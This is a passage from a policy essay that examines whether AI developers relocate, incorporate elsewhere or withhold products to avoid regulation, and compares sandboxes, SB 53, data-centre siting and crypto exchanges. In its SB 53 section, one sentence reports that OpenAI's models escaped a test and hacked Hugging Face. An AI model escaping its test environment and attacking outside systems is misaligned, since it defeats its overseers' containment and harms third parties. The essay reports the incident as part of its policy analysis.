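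Two historians, Daniela Blei and Tamara Venit-Shelton, expect political support to run out. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *History suggests there won’t be enough political will for ‘freedom cities’* (2026), they describe the farming colonies that California planned and built from 1917. The state abandoned the second, at Delhi, after spending $2.5 million in four years. In the 1930s the Roosevelt administration proposed 100 "greenbelt towns" and finished three before Congress cut off funding. The comparison is imperfect because those projects needed public subsidies, whereas private developers would pay for most of a Freedom City. It holds better for legal privileges, since a developer would be investing for decades in reliance on exemptions that a later Congress could repeal, much as Honduras did.

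### Senator Cruz's sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets selected companies operate under relaxed or supervised rules for a limited time, without requiring a new city. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. Under the bill, a company that develops or uses AI could request a waiver from a federal regulation that impeded its work. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme and coordinate the agencies whose rules were affected. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Draft bill from Ted Cruz would establish a federal AI sandbox* (2025), the draft included a review of each product's health, safety, consumer and financial risks.

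At a hearing covered by FedScoop, Cruz said each waiver would last two years, under a written agreement making the company responsible for reducing health and consumer risks. Companies could renew for up to ten years in total. The programme would end after twelve years, according to Legisletter's *S. 2750*, which lists the bill's latest action as its referral to committee on the day Cruz introduced it.

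The bill's supporters are mostly ordinary businesses. *WTAS*, a Senate Commerce Committee collection of endorsements, includes the chip designer Arm, which welcomed a clear waiver process, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association. Neither is known to want to leave the American state, and commercial interest is enough to explain their support.

A sandbox could be useful even to people who like regulation, because agencies often don't know which of their rules matter. Under the Cruz bill, Congress would receive regular reports on how often agencies waived or changed rules, according to Akin Gump's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework*. But counting waivers mostly shows which rules companies dislike. To learn whether a rule was needed, Congress would have to know what happened to the people the rule used to protect.

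### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah already runs similar programs. It opened a sandbox for legal services in 2020 and one for all industries in 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, which presents the state as a model. A 2024 law added an office for AI policy, which can sign an agreement with a company to relax particular state rules. An agreement lasts a year and can be extended once for another year, and every rule it does not expressly change still applies.

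On 5 October 2026, a pilot began that lets an AI system from Nolla Health write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the pilot's stages that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before it takes effect. Physicians then review decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

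This is a sensible way to relax a rule, because each reduction in oversight depends on a record that someone has checked. But a small trial can miss rare harms. If physicians found no dangerous prescription among 500 patients, the true rate could still be about 0.6 percent (a standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of cases to get the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). That is probably acceptable for acne cream, but a trial of 500 supervised users would reveal almost nothing about the risk from a model that might help one user in ten million make a weapon, and the victims would be people outside the trial.

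Utah can waive only its own rules, so if the FDA decided that the company's prescribing software was a medical device, the company would need federal permission. Cruz's bill would address this kind of obstacle.

| Tool | What it waives | Who grants it | How long | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom City (Bell's draft) | State law and most federal environmental, labour, health and tax law | Congress, then three cabinet secretaries | Meant to last | Unsettled |
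| SANDBOX Act | Particular federal regulations | Federal agencies, through the White House science office | Two years, up to ten in total | The company agrees to reduce risks; state injury law mostly remains |
| Utah's programme | Particular state rules | The state's AI office, by agreement | One year, plus one extension | The company, except where the agreement changes a rule |

Only the first of these is a separate jurisdiction. The others let a company stay where it is and negotiate over particular rules, and the government can let the permission lapse if the experiment goes badly.

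### Picking the easiest sandbox

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox or join one. These sandboxes offer companies less than Cruz's would. A company gets advice from the regulator and protection from fines if it follows an agreed plan in good faith, but it remains liable for damage to other people.

Legal scholars who have studied the European sandboxes warn that companies may apply wherever supervision is most lenient. The risk is greater because the Act intends participation to have the same legal effects throughout the EU. A small country could therefore attract start-ups with a lenient sandbox while most of the eventual customers, and most of the people at risk, lived elsewhere. Tiebout assumed there were no such spillovers. Common European rules for running sandboxes could limit the problem, but they cannot easily make 27 regulators equally strict or well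 staffed.

American states have some protection against this, because a permission granted by one state does not apply in another. If Nevada set up a laxer programme than Utah's, Nolla could use it to treat patients in Nevada, but it would still need Utah's agreement to treat patients in Utah. Most of the harm from a bad waiver would fall on residents of the state that granted it, who can vote out the officials responsible.

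### Data centres on federal land

The fastest-moving part of this agenda, building data centres on federal land, involves no new jurisdiction. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to speed up their construction, partly by opening federal land to them. By September 2026 companies had proposed at least 12 data centres on more than 17,500 acres of Bureau of Land Management land in western states, including one near Hermiston, Oregon (News From The States' *Data centers proposed on federal land in eastern Oregon, western states* (2026)). Together they would cover about a third of the 50,000 acres that the Frontier Foundation wants for an average Freedom City.

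The order mostly changes how quickly a company can get a site and its permits. It does not change the rules on AI models, including SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. State law generally still applies on such land unless it conflicts with federal law. Companies want these sites for space and electricity, and would want them just as much without the Freedom City proposals.

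## Where AI companies incorporate, build and sell, and why

In July 2025, Andreessen Horowitz changed its management company's state of incorporation from Delaware to Nevada. Its main offices stayed in California, although KCMO Talk Radio's *Venture Firm Andreessen Horowitz Leaves Delaware* described the firm as moving its corporate headquarters to Nevada.

News about technology companies "leaving" often mixes up four separate choices: a company's legal home, where its staff work, where its servers run, and which countries it sells in. AI developers have made these choices at different times and for different reasons, very rarely citing an AI safety law among them.

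### Legal home

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose Court of Chancery decides business disputes without juries and has a long record of rulings. In January 2024 the court cancelled Musk's $55 billion pay package at Tesla after a shareholder sued. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Musk then advised people never to incorporate in Delaware. He reincorporated SpaceX and Tesla in Texas. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025, long after both companies had left the state.

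Andreessen Horowitz explained its own move in Ramaswamy, Hill and McKinley (2025), in *We’re Leaving Delaware, And We Think You Should Consider Leaving Too*. The post complains that Delaware's judges had become subjective and at times seemed biased against technology founders. It prefers Nevada for these reasons:

- Nevada has written into statute the presumption that directors act in good faith, so judges cannot weaken it. In Delaware, judges created the rule and can change it.
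- A shareholder who wants damages from a Nevada director must prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law.
- Only shareholders with at least 15 percent of a Nevada company can inspect its books. In Delaware any shareholder with a proper purpose can ask.

The post does not mention AI rules. It mentions that the firm's partners have a direct personal interest, because they sit on the boards of companies the firm funds, and that some were reconsidering whether to serve on Delaware boards.

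The leading AI developers have mostly not followed other companies out of Delaware. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed in October 2026, lists Delaware as its state of incorporation and San Francisco as its main office. OpenAI is also a Delaware company. Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023, before any state had passed a law on frontier models. Delaware was still by far the most common state of incorporation for companies going public, according to Bloomberg's *Delaware Incorporation Is Still Popular Among IPOs* (2025).

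Most of the companies listed in Mayer Brown (2026) as leaving Delaware have a founder or a dominant shareholder whom other shareholders might sue. This explains who left better than exit beliefs do. Andreessen has a documented tie to exit projects, Musk has a looser one, and Armstrong's Coinbase also left, but the list includes Dropbox, the games company Roblox and the shopping mall owner Simon Property Group as well. A belief in exit could help explain why Andreessen Horowitz urged others to leave when, as it admitted, it could have moved quietly. The firm also had a commercial reason, because its partners are exposed to lawsuits at every Delaware company whose board they join.

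Incorporation is probably the closest thing to the market in governments that Friedman wanted. Companies can choose among fifty states, and moving is cheap. Delaware gets about a quarter of its revenue from the companies registered there, and it amended its law in March 2025 to keep them. Wilson Sonsini reports that many companies then decided to wait and see. However, directors and controlling shareholders usually propose the move. Small shareholders, who lose some of their power to sue, can vote against it, but a dominant owner may outvote them.

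Where a company incorporates can also affect AI safety, even without AI-specific law. Delaware had no frontier AI law, but its charity and company law gave it a say in how OpenAI makes safety decisions. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit, so the state's attorney general could review its plan to restructure. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025), OpenAI dropped its initial proposal to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business after prompting from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under the final terms, the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security.

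### Headquarters and staff

In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California amid a dispute over charity law. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* explains that a $19 billion funding deal depended on OpenAI's restructuring, and that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could sue or impose conditions. OpenAI replied that it had "no plans to leave" (Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025)).

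Moving its headquarters out of California might not have freed OpenAI from the state attorney general's oversight. The agreement the two sides signed in October (California Attorney General, 2025) states that his powers cover out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit was already such a charity. To escape his oversight, it would have had to move its assets and business out of the state, and he could have gone to court to stop it.

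Under the agreement, Bonta would not object to the restructuring. OpenAI promised to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new company in California, and its safety committee kept the power to halt a model's release. But the promise to stay is subject to the directors' legal duties, and OpenAI only has to give 21 days' notice before moving. In a statement to Fortune (2025), Bonta listed the promise among the concessions he had won. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of a later Journal report, Altman had personally assured him about two weeks earlier that the company would stay and expand.

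When Musk moved the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, he cited a new California law that bars schools from requiring teachers to tell parents about a child's gender identity. He did not blame an AI law, and his AI company stayed in the Bay Area at the time.

### Data centres

Training a frontier model takes as much electricity as a city uses, so developers look for places that can supply it soon, and they often rent computing capacity. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors, traced Anthropic's commitments through its suppliers' filings. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters, under a contract that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. It also has a twenty-year lease on a planned 401-megawatt campus in Kentucky. Anthropic supports stricter AI rules but rents from Musk's company, so readers can infer very little about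 its politics from the location of its servers.

The most important foreign projects are in the Persian Gulf. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati company G42 agreed to build the first part of the campus, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In November 2025, xAI and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia.

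Gulf states have cheap energy, empty land, rulers who can approve a site quickly, and a great deal of money to invest. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, was one of the first backers of OpenAI's American data centre programme and has also invested in xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI also cited Abu Dhabi's location, saying that up to half the world's people live within 2,000 miles of it, and said it wanted friendly countries to build on American AI instead of Chinese.

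These projects do not avoid any AI safety law that would otherwise apply, because neither the AI Act nor SB 53 depends on where a developer trains its models. They also leave the companies dependent on the American government, because exporting advanced chips to the Gulf requires an American licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, on condition that they met security requirements.

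Critics warn that the host government gains power over the developer. Amodei made this argument in a memo that Wired published in July 2025. He opposed large training clusters in the Gulf because authoritarian governments might use them as leverage, but he was willing to take investment from the region. The distinction is reasonable because a government can seize a building on its own territory much more easily than it can use a minority shareholding to control a company abroad. But a developer that depends on an investor for its next round of funding may still find it hard to refuse that investor's requests.

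American towns have been making it harder to build data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, examined 42 local measures on data centres, of which 33 dated from 2026, six from 2025 and two from 2024. Fourteen were temporary bans, which councils mostly justified as giving them time to study the effects and write permanent rules. The researchers gathered their examples during 2026 and did not try to find every one, so they may have missed older measures, but the increase is too large for that to explain much of it. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres with at least 86 percent in favour. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a campus for OpenAI and Oracle is under construction, voters decided that any future tax incentive for a data centre must go to a vote.

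*State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, an alert to developers from the law firm McGuireWoods, counted more than 100 local bans or restrictions on data centres by August 2026 and moratorium proposals in at least 15 states. McGuireWoods estimates that these measures have blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects. The research group Data Center Watch published the same figure in early 2025, so the total is probably higher now. McGuireWoods also reports that Texas, where companies often go to escape regulation, stopped new data centre connections to its grid until an audit was complete.

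People support these measures because of noise, water use and electricity bills, and rarely because of what a model can do. New York shows that a state can attract AI staff while turning away the servers they use. The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026) reported on 8 July that Anthropic was taking a whole 16-story building in Manhattan, up from 15,000 square feet in the city. Six days later the governor imposed the country's first statewide pause on permits for large data centres.

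### Markets

In May 2023, Sam Altman warned that OpenAI might leave the EU, but he withdrew the warning two days later (DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*). OpenAI would have been leaving a market, since its headquarters and servers were elsewhere. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* that Altman's main objection was that the draft AI Act might label large general-purpose models "high risk", which would bring heavier duties.

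Companies have gone further with individual products. The best-known cases are these:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Rule the company or regulator cited |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, about two months after most countries | Data protection law |
| Meta's AI assistant | Meta postponed it in June 2024 and released a limited version in March 2025 | Data protection law, because Meta wanted to train on users' posts |
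| Meta's Llama models that can interpret images | From September 2024, the licence gave no rights to companies based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation, mainly data protection law |
| Apple Intelligence | Arrived on iPhones in April 2025, about five months after the United States | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, nearly three months after the United States | OpenAI named no particular rule |

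Apple is not a frontier developer, but its case shows that competition law can also delay AI products. None of the companies in these cases mainly blamed the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. OpenAI held Sora back from Britain too, where the AI Act does not apply. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulators for delays that may have other causes, such as a shortage of chips.

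Withholding a product is still the only kind of exit that developers have repeatedly used in response to rules. They give up little by doing so because they can release the product later. Meta's licence was the harshest case because it stopped European start-ups from building on a model that their American competitors could download for free. Europeans could still use finished products that contained the model.

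AI companies have so far responded to the AI Act more by disputing paperwork than by leaving the European market. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign but kept offering its AI assistant in Europe. In a policy paper for European governments, OpenAI (2026) boasted that it was the first American developer to sign.

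### Before and after SB 53

California's SB 53 is a direct test of whether AI safety laws drive developers away. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, it took effect in January 2026, and several of the companies it covers are headquartered in the Bay Area. If the law had driven them out, we would expect them to have cut back or at least stopped expanding there, moved teams to states without such a law, or blamed the law when they opened offices elsewhere.

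No public evidence shows that any frontier developer has moved staff or training because of SB 53 or any other AI safety law. The companies have expanded quickly in California. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026, according to *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026). Not all of them work in San Francisco, but Anthropic has nearly a million square feet in the city's Financial District, including a 13-year lease on a building it will start to occupy in 2027. A lease that long suggests the company does not expect to leave California because of its laws.

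Neely's *This time, San Francisco’s office boom is flowing south* (2026) reports that OpenAI took a large lease in Silicon Valley in the same period. Tenants across San Francisco leased about 6.4 million square feet in the first half of 2026, close to a thirty-year record, and The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026) attributes much of the increase to AI companies. Dina's *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (2026) reports that one San Francisco district accounts for about a quarter of AI firms' national demand for office space.

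Office vacancy rates are less useful because the available measures cover different buildings and show different trends. The property firm CBRE found that San Francisco's rate fell from 34.7 to 29.7 percent in the year to mid-2026 (The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026)). Kaufman cites one later measure below 20 percent and another, from the data firm Yardi, of 26.8 percent, slightly higher than the year before.

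A lack of AI rules does not seem to have attracted developers to the places outside California where they opened large new offices. New York passed its own frontier law several months before Anthropic finalised its Manhattan lease. Illinois now has one too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Most AI training took place outside California even before SB 53. Developers had started building very large clusters in Texas and Tennessee by 2024, because California's electricity is expensive and big connections to its grid take years. The many new servers in Texas after January 2026 therefore can't be attributed to the law.

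The comparison cannot rule out a small effect. If SB 53 had deterred one hire in twenty, nobody would notice in a company that grew more than fivefold in under two years. A developer could also put a new team in Austin without explaining why. California's AI industry might have grown even faster without the law, but we cannot observe what would have happened.

A bigger limitation is that SB 53 gave developers very little reason to move. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how legislators weakened the bill by dropping safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied them. Developers also could not have escaped the law just by moving their offices. The null result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that any AI safety law will drive developers out of the state, but only weak evidence against the claim that a much harsher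 one would.

OpenAI has since engaged with California's government instead of leaving the state. It had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law had not covered the incident. OpenAI may have wanted to repair its reputation or to help shape a law it expected to get tougher anyway. Either would be a use of voice by a company that plans to stay.

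In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend whether to require outside verification, auditors inside companies and ways to shut models down (Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Unlike a requirement to publish a safety framework, a requirement to host auditors could make the location of an office matter, especially if the rule covered only premises in California.

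### What the threats achieved

The main disputes in which companies left, or raised the possibility of leaving, had different results:

| Dispute | What the companies wanted | What they got | Did they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2023 | No automatic "high risk" label for general-purpose models | Parliament left the label out | No |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | A veto | A veto | No |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | No objection from California | No objection, with conditions | No |
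| Delaware company law, 2024–25 | Less exposure to shareholder suits | Partial changes to the law | Tesla and Andreessen Horowitz did |

The timing suggests that OpenAI's threat to leave Europe achieved very little. In a second article, based on documents that Time obtained from the European Commission, Perrigo (2023) showed that OpenAI had been lobbying on this point since June 2022. In a seven-page paper that September, the company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Committees of the European Parliament approved a separate category for such models on 11 May 2023, almost two weeks before Altman spoke. Altman himself told Reuters he had heard that the draft would be "pulled back". Months of ordinary lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft explain the change better than his remark does.

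The warning about SB 1047 may have worked better. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the bill's author that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. This was more a prediction about other people than a threat, and it suited OpenAI, which wanted to stop the bill. Newsom vetoed it the next month. His main stated reason was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people use them, but he also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he clearly had the industry's presence in mind.

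Both sides made concessions in the restructuring. OpenAI made its largest in May 2025, four months before the report that it might move, by agreeing to leave the nonprofit in control. The possibility of leaving still had some value in October, because OpenAI could offer to stay. That promise gave Bonta a public success, though OpenAI would probably have stayed anyway.

Commercial interest explains all four disputes without reference to exit beliefs. Altman's stake in Praxis is not needed to explain why OpenAI would try to save a $19 billion deal, and Google and Microsoft, which have no known tie to exit projects, lobbied Brussels for much the same changes. Companies actually left only in the Delaware dispute, where leaving was easy. If OpenAI had carried out its threat to leave Europe, it would have lost its customers there. Its threat to relocate would have required moving thousands of people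 whom competitors in San Francisco would gladly have hired.

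## When an AI developer would gain by moving away from regulation

Companies have left Delaware over shareholder lawsuits, but there is no public record of a frontier developer leaving California over an AI safety law. A simple comparison of costs explains most of this difference. A developer's yearly gain from moving is

G = (C + D) − (C′ + D′) − M/T − L − P

and a developer that cares only about money should move when G is positive. The terms mean the following:

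- C is the yearly cost of complying with the rules at home, such as audits, paperwork and the staff to do them.
- D is the yearly cost of delay at home, meaning what the developer loses because the rules make it train, use or sell a model later than it otherwise would.
- C′ and D′ are the same two costs after the move.
- M is the one-off cost of moving, and T is the number of years over which the developer spreads it.
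- L is the income or supplies the developer loses each year by moving, such as customers, electricity or chips.
- P is the expected penalty per year, so a $1 billion fine with a one in ten chance counts as $100 million.

Belief is deliberately left out of the formula. Someone who values independence for its own sake might move even when G is negative, so moving at an obvious loss would be good evidence that a developer holds exit beliefs, while moving at a gain would be almost no evidence.

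### Three rules, three answers

All the figures in this table are illustrative and assume that moving costs $5 billion, spread over five years. For a company with about 5,300 employees, like Anthropic, that is about $940,000 per employee to cover replacing people who refuse to move, ending leases early and months of disrupted work.

| Rule at home | Yearly saving from escaping it | Yearly cost of the move | Gain before L and P |
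|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law costing $50 million a year | $0.05 billion | $1 billion | −$0.95 billion |
| Rule tied to sales | Nothing | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 75-day wait, with a year of progress worth $30 billion | $6.2 billion | $1 billion | $5.2 billion |

A developer would lose money by moving to escape the disclosure law, even if the new host had no rules and nobody punished the company. To break even, it would have to move for less than $250 million or spread the cost over a hundred years.

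A rule tied to sales applies wherever the developer is based, so C′ equals C and the developer pays for a move that saves it nothing. The EU's AI Act mostly works this way. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which classifies ways companies might sidestep the Act, quotes a suggestion that its wide scope may be "a push to eliminate opportunities for regulatory arbitrage". A developer could save C without moving by withdrawing from Europe, but it would usually lose more in profit than it saved. If compliance cost $200 million a year and European sales brought in $3 billion of annual profit before that cost, withdrawing would leave the developer $2.8 billion a year worse off.

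In November 2026, Amodei proposed a range for how long a developer should wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The midpoint of that range is 75 days. If a year of progress is worth $30 billion to the developer, it would lose about $6.2 billion by waiting that long. Moving pays only if lost income, lost supplies and expected penalties total less than about $5.2 billion a year.

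### How much a delay costs

The $6.2 billion figure applies only if the developer loses 75 days every year. If it lost them only once, the loss would average about $1.2 billion a year over the same five years, leaving only about $230 million to cover L and P. A rule that applies to every new model therefore gives a developer a much stronger reason to leave than a single pause of the same length.

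Calendar days are also a poor measure of lost progress. Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Amodei called that "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. At $30 billion a year, six weeks would cost about $3.5 billion. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). At the same rate, that delay would cost at most $250 million.

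They were measuring different things, and when it can sell the model probably matters more to a company deciding whether to move than when the model becomes dangerous. Even so, estimates of D can differ by a factor of more than ten for the same delay. Lifland thought the proposed waiting period would matter more than the postponed training. In his project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days after every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stressed that both figures are very uncertain.

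Governments have already imposed delays of this size on particular products. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they completed a compulsory security assessment (Abiri). In June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Neither company left. Baidu's customers were in China, where the rule applied, so moving its offices would have gained it nothing.

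D also depends on whether competitors have to wait. If every American developer waits 75 days, none of them loses customers to a domestic rival that didn't, so waiting is more bearable. But a common rule also makes escaping more tempting, because a developer that escaped alone would gain a very valuable 75-day lead over all the others. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, discusses the same problem between countries to explain why a slowdown by one of them alone would not work.

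Some developers may mind waiting less than the formula implies. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that calls to slow down may be sincere, but thinks a slower pace would also suit the leading companies by giving them time to deal with the overhangs that rapid model progress creates. If he is right, part of D benefits them, and a developer that values the extra time has less reason to leave.

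### Routes that cost less than moving the company

Relocating the whole company is the most expensive route because it incurs all of M. It lowers C′ and D′ only if the rule depends on where the company is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers rules that would cover both models trained in a country and models trained by companies headquartered there. To escape such rules, a developer would have to move both its headquarters and its training, and it would still have to follow any rules that applied to its sales.

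Training through a foreign affiliate mainly lowers M, because the parent company keeps its offices and most of its staff while a subsidiary rents a data centre in a country that doesn't impose the wait. D′ falls to nearly zero if the rule covers only training in the home country, but if it covers the whole corporate group, the developer saves nothing and adds to P.

Chinese companies have already used foreign data centres in this way, though to get round American export controls rather than a safety law. The Korean news report *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026) cites a Financial Times article from November 2025 that found Alibaba and ByteDance training their newest models in South-East Asia, on advanced Nvidia chips rented from foreign operators. A year later the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop restricted users from renting computing power they could not buy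 (EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule requires licences for sales to third-party data centres in five additional countries. The route had been public for at least a year before Washington moved to close it, which is long enough to train a competitive model when developers are only a few months apart.

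A developer can also stay where it is and use its best model only internally. If the law covers only models that companies sell, internal deployment brings C′ and D′ close to zero, and M is zero. The cost appears in L, because the developer gives up the income from selling that model. For most of the industry's history this would have been absurd, since a model earned money only through customers. It makes more sense once a model speeds up its owner's research, because the developer can sell an older model while the newer one helps build the next. A developer would probably do this for months rather than years, since it needs income to pay for computing power.

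Amodei's waiting period reverses the incentive. It would let a developer sell a new model but not use it to improve later ones, so keeping the model in-house would achieve nothing. But the rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could release many small improvements and argue that none was significant. Lifland's estimates generously assumed that the wait would apply to every improvement. If it didn't, D would be much lower, and the developer could get most of the benefit of leaving while staying where it is.

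Releasing open weights from a permissive country changes C′ and D′ for rules about release. A foreign affiliate publishes the model, and people in the strict country download it. L may be large, because competitors can then offer the same model for little more than the cost of running it. The route therefore suits a company that wants influence or earns its money from something else much better than it suits OpenAI or Anthropic. P is probably lower for users than for the publisher, since a government would struggle to pursue everyone who has a copy.

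*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that if governments restrict access to open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to offshore providers and informal channels, where nobody can see what they are doing. This is a stronger reason for regulators to offer an alternative than to allow the release of a model that is dangerous in anybody's hands, because supervision ends once the weights are public.

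### Cheaper moves and scarcer chips

M could become much smaller if AI did more of the research, because much of M is the cost of moving or replacing specialists. If AI systems let a tenth as many people run the same research, a developer would need to persuade only those people to move. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Faster research also raises D, because the developer then loses more progress with each day of waiting.

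If automation cut M by half, from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, the developer would save $500 million a year over five years. It would still lose $450 million a year by moving away from a disclosure law. The wait would become somewhat easier to escape, but this change is small compared with the effect of chips.

A developer whose research is mostly automated needs fewer people and more computing power. If it lost a fifth of its chips by moving, and progress fell in proportion, it would lose $6 billion of the $30 billion a year, more than it would gain by escaping a 75-day wait. Most countries could not supply even the remaining four-fifths. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that data centres in most countries outside the main centres of computing lack the processors for training or advanced use, and that new laws or national strategies cannot make up for this.

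The few places with enough electricity and chips have other drawbacks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly treat data centres as a way to hurt a rival. A developer abroad might have to pay for more protection or accept a risk that its insurers will not cover. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that the developer's home government could also make access to very large amounts of computing power conditional on obeying safety rules. L would then include nearly everything the developer needs to train a model.

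The same shortage limits countries that want to attract developers with good law instead of lax law. After Washington's treatment of Anthropic in the summer of 2026, Austria tried to attract leading AI companies by offering legal stability under the AI Act. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) questions whether legal stability can replace American computing power. The offer does fit the formula, since a developer might accept a higher C′ in exchange for a predictable D′. Predictability also affects T. A company that fears its host will change the rules after two years, as Próspera's host did after a few more years, has to recover the $5 billion in two years instead of five. M/T then rises to $2.5 billion a year, and the gain from escaping the wait falls to about $3.7 billion before L and P.

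### Crypto exchanges

Cryptocurrency exchanges show what happens when M is tiny. Changpeng Zhao founded Binance in Shanghai in summer 2017, and it left China within months when the government shut down trading. It moved to Japan, whose regulator warned it in March 2018 for operating without registration. It then announced plans to set up in Malta, but Malta's regulator stated in 2020 that it had never licensed the company. By then Zhao was arguing that Binance didn't need a headquarters.

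FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021. The Bahamas had passed a law for digital asset businesses the year before, and Bankman-Fried also complained about Hong Kong's strict quarantine. FTX had only a few hundred employees, so the move cost little.

Both companies had a lot to gain because they offered risky products that American rules would have restricted or banned, so C + D at home included whole lines of business. They needed no scarce hardware, since an exchange can run on rented servers almost anywhere. Customers could reach them online, so L was also small as long as they could keep customers in the countries they were avoiding.

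Binance kept many of its American customers while publicly claiming to exclude them. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking American laws on money laundering and sanctions and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Zhao also pleaded guilty, resigned as chief executive and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in 2025. Binance survived, and since the offences covered about five years, the penalty works out at less than $1 billion a year, which may well have been less than the American business was worth. Even a very large fine can therefore be too small to deter a company from moving if it comes years later.

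FTX is a better example of harm to outsiders. It collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing, and most of those customers lived outside the Bahamas. The Bahamas had attracted the company with a suitable law but lacked the staff to supervise a business of that size. American prosecutors had Bankman-Fried extradited for trial, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

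The crypto exchanges are a poor guide to what a frontier developer would do with its headquarters or training, but a better one to what might happen with open weights or a small research affiliate, since both can be moved quickly. Zhao's idea of a company with no fixed base partly resembles exit ideology, but Binance had such strong commercial reasons to keep moving that it is hard to tell how much his beliefs mattered.

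### Polluting industries

Economists have spent decades testing the pollution haven hypothesis, the idea that polluting industries move to countries with lax environmental rules. They mostly found little effect in early studies, but later found one by looking more carefully at which industries could move.

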